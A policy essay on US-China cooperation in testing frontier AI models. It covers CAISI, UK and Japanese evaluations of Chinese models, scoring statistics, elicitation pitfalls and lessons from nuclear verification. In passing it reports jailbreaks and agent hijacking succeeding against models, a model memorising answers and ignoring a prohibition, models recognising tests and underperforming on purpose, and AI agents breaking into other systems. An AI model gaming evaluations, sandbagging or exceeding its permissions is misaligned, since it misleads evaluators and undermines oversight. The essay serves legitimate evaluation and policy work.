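CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*, malicious instructions were 12 times more likely to hijack an agent running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 than one running on an American model. When testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

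Later evaluations covered a quick succession of leading Chinese models. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had become the most capable Chinese model but was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2 followed in June. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

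CAISI compares models with item response theory, a method developed for human exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of succeeding at a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI presents the results on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one on the same task, or about a 91 percent chance. CAISI fitted the overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, then looked for the American model closest in ability to GLM-5.2.

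The formula gives each model a single ability score, but real models are better at some tasks than others, so "six months behind" is an average of very different gaps. On one set of high school competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 percent and Anthropic's much more capable Mythos Preview scored 95.0 percent, a difference within the margin of error. On PortBench, which tests how well a model rewrites programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1 percent.

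Separate groups have reached similar estimates for cyber abilities alone. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus released four to seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed its successor, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most openly malicious hacking questions, but never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks in building attack code. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. The independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5 had found the same weakness in that model. No publicly known hijacking attack succeeded against GLM-5.2. Since users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, CAISI treats these scores as the least that a determined attacker could get from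 it.

Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, warned on 14 August that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and delayed the release of its weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques still got past those safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, and the same attacks failed against safeguarded versions of its Claude models. Their conclusion about GLM-5.3's abilities is easier to accept because it agrees with Z.ai's warning and with a CAISI assessment that rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

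### Joint tests without China

Several governments already test models together. The international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union as members, but not China. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers compared their methods on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages. No Chinese team took part in the first three exercises. According to NIST, the network has also published key practices and open questions on measurement, which a joint working group could adopt or dispute.

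The assessment of Kimi K3 better shows what two governments can do under time pressure. UK AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July, a week after the model's release and before its weights were due to become public. They had to run fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, and they labelled the results preliminary. A US-China group could hardly work faster at first, but it could make the same compromise by running a few tests within days and a fuller set later.

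### Chinese lines and American comparisons

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It sets red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger precautions. These thresholds cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

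The laboratory tested models against these lines in the first edition of its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for which Concordia AI carried out the biological and chemical tests. No model crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line in biology and chemistry. Concordia AI has since set up a monitoring platform that regularly scores models from Chinese and Western developers on cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Other Chinese institutions also build their own tests, including *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

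Z.ai joined this work after releasing GLM-5.3. With Concordia AI, it wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion framework for open-weight models that appeared in November 2026. The framework keeps the red and yellow lines but asks developers setting the margin of safety to consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope.

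A company that sells access to a model through its own servers can watch for abuse and block a customer, but a company that publishes the weights cannot recall a downloaded file. Tse and colleagues therefore want precautions for open-weight models to start at a lower score on hacking tests. This is a striking position for a company that had just published the world's most capable open-weight model for hacking. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

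TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, takes a broader view. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, covers flaws in the technology, dangers in its use and wider effects on society. These include loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but also many everyday harms. Tse and colleagues cite TC260's advice that open-source developers and communities should work together on risk disclosure rules, prohibited uses and security obligations. The advice assigns responsibilities but doesn't specify which test score is too high.

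In the United States, companies have mostly set their own thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, classed a model as "High" risk in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and as "Critical" if it could help an expert create a dangerous new one. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models have no such thresholds.

| Source | Risks covered | How it judges a result |
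|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Cyber, biology, manipulation, loss of control | Yellow lines for warning, red lines for unacceptable outcomes |
| Tse and colleagues | Misuse and accidents with open-weight models | The same lines, with earlier triggers |
| TC260 | Technical flaws, dangerous uses, social effects | Broad guidance on duties and precautions |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement | "High" and "Critical" levels of ability |
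| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Cyber, hijacking, refusals, general ability | Comparison with dated American models |

Comparing Chinese models with American ones shows officials who is ahead, but it is a poor measure of danger. If the best American model can already build serious attack tools, a Chinese model six months behind may soon be able to as well. A joint group would need absolute thresholds like the Chinese ones, and enough agreement about tests to decide whether a model has crossed them. The categories overlap most for cyberattacks and biology, so those would be the easiest places to start.

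### Chinese objections

Cai Cuihong refuses to accept American-defined assessment frameworks partly out of worry about American motives. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai also warns against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation gives some support to this worry. A main finding was that DeepSeek was contributing to the rapid growth in the use of Chinese models, and according to BABL AI, the evaluation also measured how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives. The American government may reasonably care about both, but neither is a danger that the two states share.

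The report on GLM-5.2 is harder to dismiss as propaganda because CAISI found the Chinese model more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models, described the settings it used and published its margins of error.

A Chinese engineer could still object to how CAISI compared safeguards. It tested American models with all the protections the public gets, including separate filters for dangerous subjects, but added none to the Chinese models. CAISI said people who host an open-weight model themselves would normally run it that way, and warned that Z.ai's own online service might give different results. The comparison is a fair test of what a criminal can do with a downloaded model, but not of how carefully Z.ai protects its paying customers.

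Z.ai and CAISI also disagreed about GLM-5.2's programming ability. Z.ai placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a test of its own. CAISI trusted that result because the test is private, so the model could not have seen it during training. That also means nobody in Beijing can check the test's quality.

Even so, some Chinese experts are open to measurement itself. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, for example, lists technical exchanges on AI safety evaluation among the narrow areas where the two countries could cooperate.

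### Two teams, one model

Suppose an American and a Chinese team test the same model, each on its own set of 200 tasks. The American team reports a score of 60 percent and the Chinese team 50 percent. Before either disputes the other's result, they should work out how large a gap chance could produce.

The uncertainty in a success rate p measured on n tasks is its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n):

- American team: √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.0346
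- Chinese team: √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.0354
- Difference between them: √(0.0346² + 0.0354²) = 0.0495

The gap is 10 points, with a 95 percent interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) of plus or minus 9.7 points, or roughly 0 to 20. If the two sets were equally hard and the teams worked identically, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large in about 4 of every 100 such comparisons.

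This calculation treats the tasks as independent. If each set consisted of 40 families of five almost identical puzzles, and the model always solved either all or none of a family, the 200 tasks would provide only as much information as 40 independent ones. The interval would then run from about −12 to 32 points. NIST AI 800-3, a guidance document, argues that testers should state the statistical model behind their analysis. A joint group would need to agree on that model before comparing results.

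Now suppose that chance plays no part. Each set contains 200 tasks, and the model solves 100 of them on its first attempt. The Chinese team allows one attempt and reports 50 percent. The American team allows a second attempt at the 100 failures, the model solves 20 of them, and the team reports 120 successes, or 60 percent. Both teams have counted honestly and correctly, and the gap is the same 10 points as before.

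Running more tasks would make this problem look worse, because unequal elicitation is a systematic error. If each team ran 2,000 tasks and the scores stayed the same, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 13 points, and the two governments might conclude that one team was incompetent or lying. An uncorrected difference in rock once caused a similar error, making Soviet nuclear tests look too large.

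To remove it, both teams would run the same tasks on the same version of the model, with the same tools, token budget, number of attempts and scoring software. Sharing tasks also lets the teams compare results one task at a time, which reduces the role of chance. Suppose 24 tasks are solved only by the American team's runs and 4 only by the Chinese team's. The gap is still 10 points, but the interval is now about 5 to 15, so chance is no longer a good explanation. The teams can then swap settings one at a time. If the Chinese score rises to 60 percent when that team allows a second attempt, the number of attempts caused the gap.

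Neither government would share every task, but a common subset would be enough to check the method. If the teams' results agree on the shared tasks but not on the secret ones, the teams should look for the explanation in the secret tasks.

CAISI already does something similar on its own. Before relying on its setup for GLM-5.2, it reproduced Z.ai's published results on two public tests. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics problems, which mostly specified the answer's format. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower.

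### How a dangerous model scored 4 percent

Japan's institute had a more extreme case of this problem when it ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3. As 日本時事新聞 reported, the model scored 0.61 out of 16 points, or 3.8 percent, while its weaker predecessor scored 17.5 percent. The testers found this suspicious and read the records, which showed that GLM-5.3 had never submitted code for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks.

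GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 points, or 52.1 percent, after three settings were changed at once, putting it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 32.6 percent. Two of the settings concerned whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning as it worked, and the third explicitly turned on its reasoning mode. The institute could not tell how much each setting had contributed. In seven tasks, GLM-5.3 gained full control over what V8 would run.

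Z.ai had reported about 8.7 points for the same model, and CAISI about 9.8. CAISI kept the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese team usually allowed one, which may explain much of the difference between their scores. A Chinese company and an American government agency had, without planning it, run something close to a parallel test and got broadly similar results. The American score was higher, which would be surprising if the Chinese company were exaggerating its model's performance.

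If a Chinese government laboratory had published the 4 percent score without investigating further, US officials might well have suspected it of hiding a dangerous model. The Japanese team found the mistake by reading its logs, so a joint group should exchange logs as well as scores wherever it can. Repeating a test that gives a surprising result need not be expensive. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost an estimated 679 dollars and took about 74 hours.

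### What the tests can miss

A model may do well on a test because the answers were in its training data. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had deliberately inserted into open-source programs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code memorized in training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can spot an insertion without understanding the flaw, even when it is disconnected from the internet. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorized code although Irregular had forbidden it to.

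Memory does not fully explain GLM-5.3's results. Irregular also gave the model thirteen simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. It completed three of them at least once, the strongest result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. A model might notice that a company's network is too tidy or that a moral dilemma looks staged, and behave better than it would in ordinary use. It might also do badly on purpose if it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. More realistic tests make recognition harder, and testers can look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may not include everything that affects its behaviour. Two teams in a joint group could therefore use the same protocol and get the same falsely reassuring score.

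Benchmarks and test conclusions also become outdated quickly. On one mathematics test in the GLM-5.2 evaluation, all five models scored between 97 and 100 percent, so the test could no longer distinguish between them. On 2 October 2026, after testing GLM-5.2, Japan's institute reported that advanced attack-writing ability had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights more than a month earlier, and on 30 October the institute released that model's much higher score.

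The two states would keep their most dangerous test tasks secret, especially those in biology. They could still compare their tests by running them separately on the same five open-weight models and exchanging only the rankings. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so two unrelated tests would rarely produce the same order by chance. Agreement would be encouraging but not conclusive, because more capable models tend to do better at almost everything, and both tests might have measured only general capability.

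## 2025 to 2026: shared fears, and what each state will not disclose

In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal published a warning that advanced AI might threaten human survival. President Trump had called such fears a hoax in September, but by late November he was talking about "joint guardrails" with China. The two governments worry about several of the same dangers, but each suspects the other of using safety talks to get ahead. A joint technical working group would also work close to information that both want to keep secret.

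### Do the two governments fear the same things?

The journal *Qiushi* explains the party's thinking to its members. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the problems of governing AI worldwide, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 added that during an "intelligence explosion", a runaway rise in AI's abilities, systems might develop goals that people did not expect and even endanger humanity's survival.

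According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and 青原 does not call for slowing AI down. The meaning of the key phrase is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as "intelligence burst".

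Other Chinese statements raise similar concerns. Version 3.0 of China's AI safety governance framework, published in September, names loss of control and malicious use among the risks, Nicolas Miailhe of the group AI Safety Connect told 张 (2026) in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged Trump that month to keep AI "under human control". In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, 钟言 (2026) called loss of control a real risk in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, an article on *Qiushi*'s website. The article also blamed the break-in on America's market-led approach, so it was partly an attack on American policy.

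Most of the dangers in the *Qiushi* essay are less exotic. 青原 mentions automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities in 2026, faked recordings of politicians, and military algorithms whose mistakes could escalate a conflict. The essay also treats inequality as a central problem, though few American officials would call it a safety risk, and cites a World Bank figure that a few developed countries hold 87 percent of large models.

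Washington's fears are harder to establish, because the president's remarks changed within weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What Trump said about AI and China |
|---|---|
| 13 September | Some regulation is necessary, but the United States must not give up its lead, and winning would help with the risks |
| 24 September | He wants to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and China agrees |
| 26 September | He would "rather not integrate" American and Chinese efforts |
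| 29 September | Working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead |
| 20 November | He and Xi have agreed on "joint guardrails" |

Four articles reported Trump's September remarks: AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026) and KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. jacquesthibs also reported the last of these remarks. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans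 in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Trump had clearly become more willing to discuss limits with China. It is less clear whether he had also become more afraid of AI, though jacquesthibs quotes him as saying of superintelligence, "It may be too super."

The rest of the American government was more worried than its president. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials were discussing guardrails with China while Trump publicly rejected them. Trump did sign an executive order in June that asks developers to submit their most capable models for voluntary government review, up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked into other systems, members of both parties in Congress called for action. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by KSL, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI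 companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

The two states' concerns therefore overlap most on hacking, where both can point to attacks that have already happened. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told China Daily that they also share the risks of biological misuse and losing control over AI agents, while they compete over chips, computing power and models. The party's journal has gone further than the American president on loss of control, which contradicts a common American assumption that only the West takes the subject seriously.

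Countries that agree on the dangers may still disagree on where to begin. 青原 advises starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Such projects might build trust, but they would teach the participants little about frontier models. 青原 also lists joint risk assessment among the areas where cooperation has stalled, and blames export controls and exclusive "clubs" of countries.

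### How cooperation could do harm

Experts who fear the same risk can still make each other less safe by studying it together, and Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways this could happen.

One concern is that safety research makes AI more capable everywhere. This could be harmful even if both states gained equally, because criminals might gain too. Miailhe gives the current example of research into how models work internally, which could raise their performance before it makes them safer.

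Cooperation could also help one state catch up with the other. A leading state might accept a discovery that improved both countries' models by the same amount, but not one that closed the gap.

The experts might also leak other national secrets, and a partner could misuse its access, for example by running harmful projects on shared computers.

Sharing with a rival can still be reasonable in principle. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues explain that Americans also benefited from fewer accidents with Soviet bombs, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing the weapon's design.

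The four harms vary with the kind of work:

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Other secrets | Openings for damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Unlikely, with some exceptions | Avoidable if the checks cover only what both sides already know | A real risk for hardware and data centres | A hidden flaw could let a state fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive subjects | No direct access, but states can bend standards to suit themselves |
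| Shared infrastructure | Possible, probably small | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | A real risk if it builds on national systems | Misused computers and hidden flaws |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | A real risk if partners share elicitation methods | A real risk for subjects such as hacking | Small for joint question sets, larger for joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise avoiding the last two. Cooperation on verification is easier because it can often be limited to what both sides already know. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others photograph them from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew beforehand how much detail the others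 would see.

Protocols suit joint work because they put existing knowledge into an agreed form. American and Chinese experts could define an AI incident and specify who should report what to whom. They could also write common standards for protecting a model's weights, while each developer kept its own security measures secret. Countries already do this with encryption, agreeing on international security requirements and building their own equipment to meet them.

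The weakness of protocols is that a company or state can push for a standard that suits its own products and present it as neutral. Bucknall and colleagues accuse Chinese actors of having used international telecommunications standards this way against foreign companies, but call such misuse the exception.

Bucknall and colleagues compared risks and left benefits for later work. That omission matters because the safest subjects may also be the least informative. A shared definition of loss of control reveals no secrets, but neither government could use it to determine whether a particular model would resist shutdown. A group that did only what was easy to defend might have little to say about the dangers that justified creating it.

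### A riskier area: getting the most out of a model

Elicitation is a good test of this ranking, because a joint group would need to know how each side did it to compare results, yet Bucknall and colleagues consider it especially sensitive. A method for measuring a model's ability can also increase it. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which testers found useful. It made language models much better at many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products.

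Suppose an American team and a Chinese team give the same open-weight model the same 100 hacking tasks, with equal computing budgets. The model solves 60 for the American team and 30 for the Chinese team, because the Americans wrote better prompts and tools.

The fears about rivals and about secrets are both justified here. If the Americans hand over their prompts and tools, the Chinese team might double its success rate without training a new model, and then use the same methods on other models. The prompts could also reveal how American specialists attack a network.

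But elicitation also involves routine information, such as the three settings that caused GLM-5.3's misleadingly low score in Japan. Developers want customers to know such settings, so sharing them with a rival tester would do little harm.

The teams could therefore exchange settings and keep their best attack methods to themselves. To find out whether one team was more skilful, they could compare complete methods on harmless programming tasks. Similar results would not prove that the teams were equally good at hacking, but a large gap would suggest that they might not be.

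Withholding the method doesn't fully protect it. Once the Chinese team hears that the Americans solved 60 tasks, it knows that a better method exists and can start looking for it. The Americans could instead report only whether the model passed an agreed threshold, but that would make it harder for the teams to explain why they disagreed. The method is probably worth little as a secret if the model is open-weight, since outsiders around the world are already trying to improve its performance, but it could be worth a great deal if the model is closed.

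Evaluations are riskier on average, as Bucknall and colleagues say, but that is a poor reason to exclude all of them, because some evaluation information is as harmless as a protocol and the group could decide item by item what to exchange.

### Why Washington might refuse

American sceptics worry first about espionage, as they did when the Cox Report ended the nuclear laboratories' exchanges. Harding (2026) reported in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that after the Beijing summit in May the United States told its whole delegation to throw away everything they had received or bought in China. Harding thought the likely reason was fear of spying. The same fear would probably make a US delegation unwilling to bring its testing software.

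Some former officials argue that the rivalry is a reason to talk. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that dialogue showed Americans where China was going with AI and what had failed. She asked whether Washington wanted to lose its chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

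This argument is a good answer to the concern that information would flow only towards Beijing. American testers can already download most leading Chinese models, but they can't learn from the files which risks Chinese officials take seriously or who can stop a release. Regular meetings might reveal both. The argument applies equally to Chinese intelligence, though, and a Chinese official who read Chu's remarks would have good reason to send experts who say very little.

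The second worry is copying through distillation, in which engineers train a model on another model's answers. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to do this, probably with their government's knowledge. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China called the accusation "groundless".

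The companies accused of copying allegedly used fraudulent accounts and networks that disguised where requests came from, so refusing to meet Chinese safety experts would not stop them. A working group could still accidentally make the copying worse, because full test records contain the model's answers and sometimes its reasoning, which is what a copier wants. Exchanging such records is safe for models that anyone can download, but for closed American models, the experts would do better to exchange scores and short descriptions of what went wrong.

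A third objection is that talks would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that with too much regulation "we'll lose the race to China". Trump complained on 26 September about people who wanted to "stop our progress". The longer quotation in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) suggests that he meant people in the US who wanted to slow AI development, though Reuters' short report makes the remark sound like a complaint about Beijing.

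A group that only assesses risks would not require anyone to pause. Talks have not prevented Washington from acting against China either. It tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). More plausibly, a company that disliked a new safety rule could cause delay by asking its government to wait for the joint group's findings, which might take years. Both governments could reduce this risk by saying at the start that neither will postpone its own rules to wait for the group.

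### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November, Representatives Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance and coding among the uses at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

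The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei. American telephone companies bought its cheap equipment despite a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace Chinese equipment. AI models would be harder to trace than telephone equipment, because a company can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into another product. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also accuses Beijing of subsidising cheap models to make other countries dependent on them.

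A joint group could do little about dependence, which is an economic and political risk, but the report's evidence on hacking is more relevant. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, and public reports said the attacker had used a Chinese-made tool running on a DeepSeek model. The chairmen also note that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. They conclude that nobody can still assume a safe six-month American lead in cybersecurity. Five months is close to six, but even a six-month lead gives defenders little time.

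The United States has a good reason to meet with the people who publish such models, which is that only they can act before publication, when it still helps. Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights suggests that the company has some concern about the problem. An agreed set of tests for Chinese developers to run before release would address the danger the chairmen describe without requiring the United States to share secrets.

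The politics would be difficult, however. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American suppliers generally need a licence to do business with it. The chairmen's report also has an annex on the company and the Chinese military's cyberspace force. American experts who met Z.ai's engineers would need to be ready to explain the meetings to Congress.

### Why Beijing might refuse

Chinese critics' first complaint is export controls. Washington blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines in 2019, of high-end Nvidia chips in October 2022, and of more chipmaking equipment a year later. Asia Times (2026) quotes the columnist Chen Xia, who expected the autumn talks to produce only "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no relief from the controls. Chen also thought that Trump was being friendly only because of the November congressional elections and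 that containment would become more obvious afterwards.

Events have partly supported Chen. Washington did tighten the controls again in November, but Trump began talking about joint guardrails after the elections, when he no longer needed a diplomatic success to win votes.

The controls would also affect the group's technical work. Asia Times reports that Chinese companies have obtained Nvidia chips through smugglers and shell companies. If foreign inspectors counted the chips in a Chinese data centre to verify how much computing power had gone into a model, they might find chips obtained this way, and American officials could use the count to enforce the controls more strictly. Verification research may be one of the safest subjects for rivals in general, but verifying computing power is awkward for China while the controls last. The group could avoid the problem at first by studying checks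 on software and models.

Blacklists create a more immediate difficulty. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, to the Entity List. Z.ai is also listed, so some of the Chinese experts best qualified to join a working group are employed by organisations that Americans must treat with caution. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers have to check foreign partners against such lists, and that export rules cover items as ordinary as encryption software. Chinese officials might think the United States wants to discuss safety while punishing the Chinese researchers who work on it.

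Washington could answer this criticism and still keep the lists by issuing a general licence for the group's agreed work. It would give up little if that work consisted of protocols and tests on public models. If it refused to do even this, that would be good evidence for the Chinese critics' view.

The broadest Chinese objection is that the United States uses safety as a pretext for containing China. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China saw Washington's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem. Beijing can cite American statements in support. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI down to make it safer, but in the same essay described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world. Two weeks later Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

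But Trump's resistance to limits also weakens the accusation that AI safety is mainly an American device for holding China back. If it were, he would have had little reason to complain that it would hold American companies back. Some people in each country think caution would benefit the other country.

Chinese officials also have their own reasons to want better risk assessments. According to 青原, AI-assisted attacks have already reached city water and power systems around the world, and no country can deal with such risks alone. If Beijing waited for Washington to lift its chip controls first, it might wait years while the attacks got worse. Sun Chenghao similarly argued that the proposed warning system for AI incidents requires the two states to recognise shared vulnerabilities but not to trust each other first.

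That reply is strongest for hacking and weakest for anything involving China's military or its supply of chips. It also doesn't oblige China to accept American tests or definitions.

### Knowledge that neither side would bring

Some secrets would be too valuable to discuss under any rules. In early December 2026, American officials urged a faster move to new forms of encryption because of unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the threat and that the American officials saw no "immediate and widespread" danger. The discoveries were separate from the results on newer, quantum-resistant encryption that Anthropic had published days earlier.

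A government that knows of such a weakness has good reasons to keep the details secret. Banks and ministries need time to replace their systems, and a published method would help criminals attack them before then. An intelligence agency might also want to exploit the weakness. Outsiders usually can't tell these motives apart.

Suppose a joint group asks whether frontier models can find new ways to break encryption. An American expert who knows of an unpublished attack can't answer honestly without revealing that it exists. Declining to answer is also risky, because if the Americans discuss nine encryption systems and refuse to discuss the tenth, their Chinese colleagues will know which one to study.

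The two sides could avoid this by agreeing beforehand to exclude the whole subject, whether or not anyone has something to hide. Neither side could then infer anything from the other's silence. But the group's work would have a permanent gap in one of the areas where AI might do the most damage, and the group would have to admit this in its reports so that readers did not mistake silence for reassurance.

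The December warning suggests a way to narrow the gap. Officials told people what to do without explaining how the attack worked. The US government could similarly advise Chinese banks to replace an old system, which would be in its own interest if criminals were likely to find the weakness and the damage would spread abroad. The banks might doubt the advice, since a hostile government could recommend a replacement it already knew how to break. They would be more likely to follow the advice if Chinese cryptographers could examine the replacement themselves.

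## 1996 to 2026: checking claims without trust

Experts can sometimes prove a statement about a secret object without showing the object. American, Russian and international experts worked out how to do this for weapons plutonium between 1996 and 2002, and in November 2026 a team from Google and several testing organisations reported a similar test of an AI model. Neither the United States nor Russia ever used the plutonium method. The AI method works between partners who already trust each other a good deal, and it can't yet show that the tested model is the one in use.

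### Plutonium in a closed container

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had more plutonium than their remaining weapons needed. They considered placing some of it permanently under monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors normally check that civilian nuclear material is not used for weapons. But those inspectors take detailed measurements, and the composition and mass of weapon components are secret. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear states to help others build bombs, and warhead measurements would help them considerably.

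The three parties began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. Thomas Shea headed the IAEA's office for the project for all six years. According to his book *The Trilateral Initiative*, inspectors would have followed warheads from the moment they came off their missiles in the most ambitious version the experts considered. In another, inspectors would have confirmed that an object was a warhead of a particular model, which required secret reference data about real warheads. The experts settled for an easier check, in which inspectors would confirm that a container held weapons-grade plutonium without trying to establish that it had ever been part of a weapon.

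Each isotope of plutonium gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies. A detector sorts the rays by energy and produces a spectrum, a graph whose peaks show the proportions of the isotopes. A second instrument counts neutrons that arrive in bursts. This count and the isotope proportions together give the plutonium's mass. The experts first looked for an instrument that could take these measurements without being able to pick up anything secret, but found none. They decided instead to let the instruments measure everything and to keep people from seeing the readings.

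An information barrier does this by enclosing the instruments and a computer in equipment that shows only "pass" or "fail". The computer answers three questions:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is there at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as there is in Russian and American weapons?
- Is the mass above the minimum agreed for that facility?

Suppose the agreed minimum is 500 grams and the container holds 3 kilograms. The computer calculates the mass, compares it with 500 grams, turns on a green light and deletes the spectrum. The light would look the same for 501 grams, so the inspector learns nothing about how much plutonium a weapon needs.

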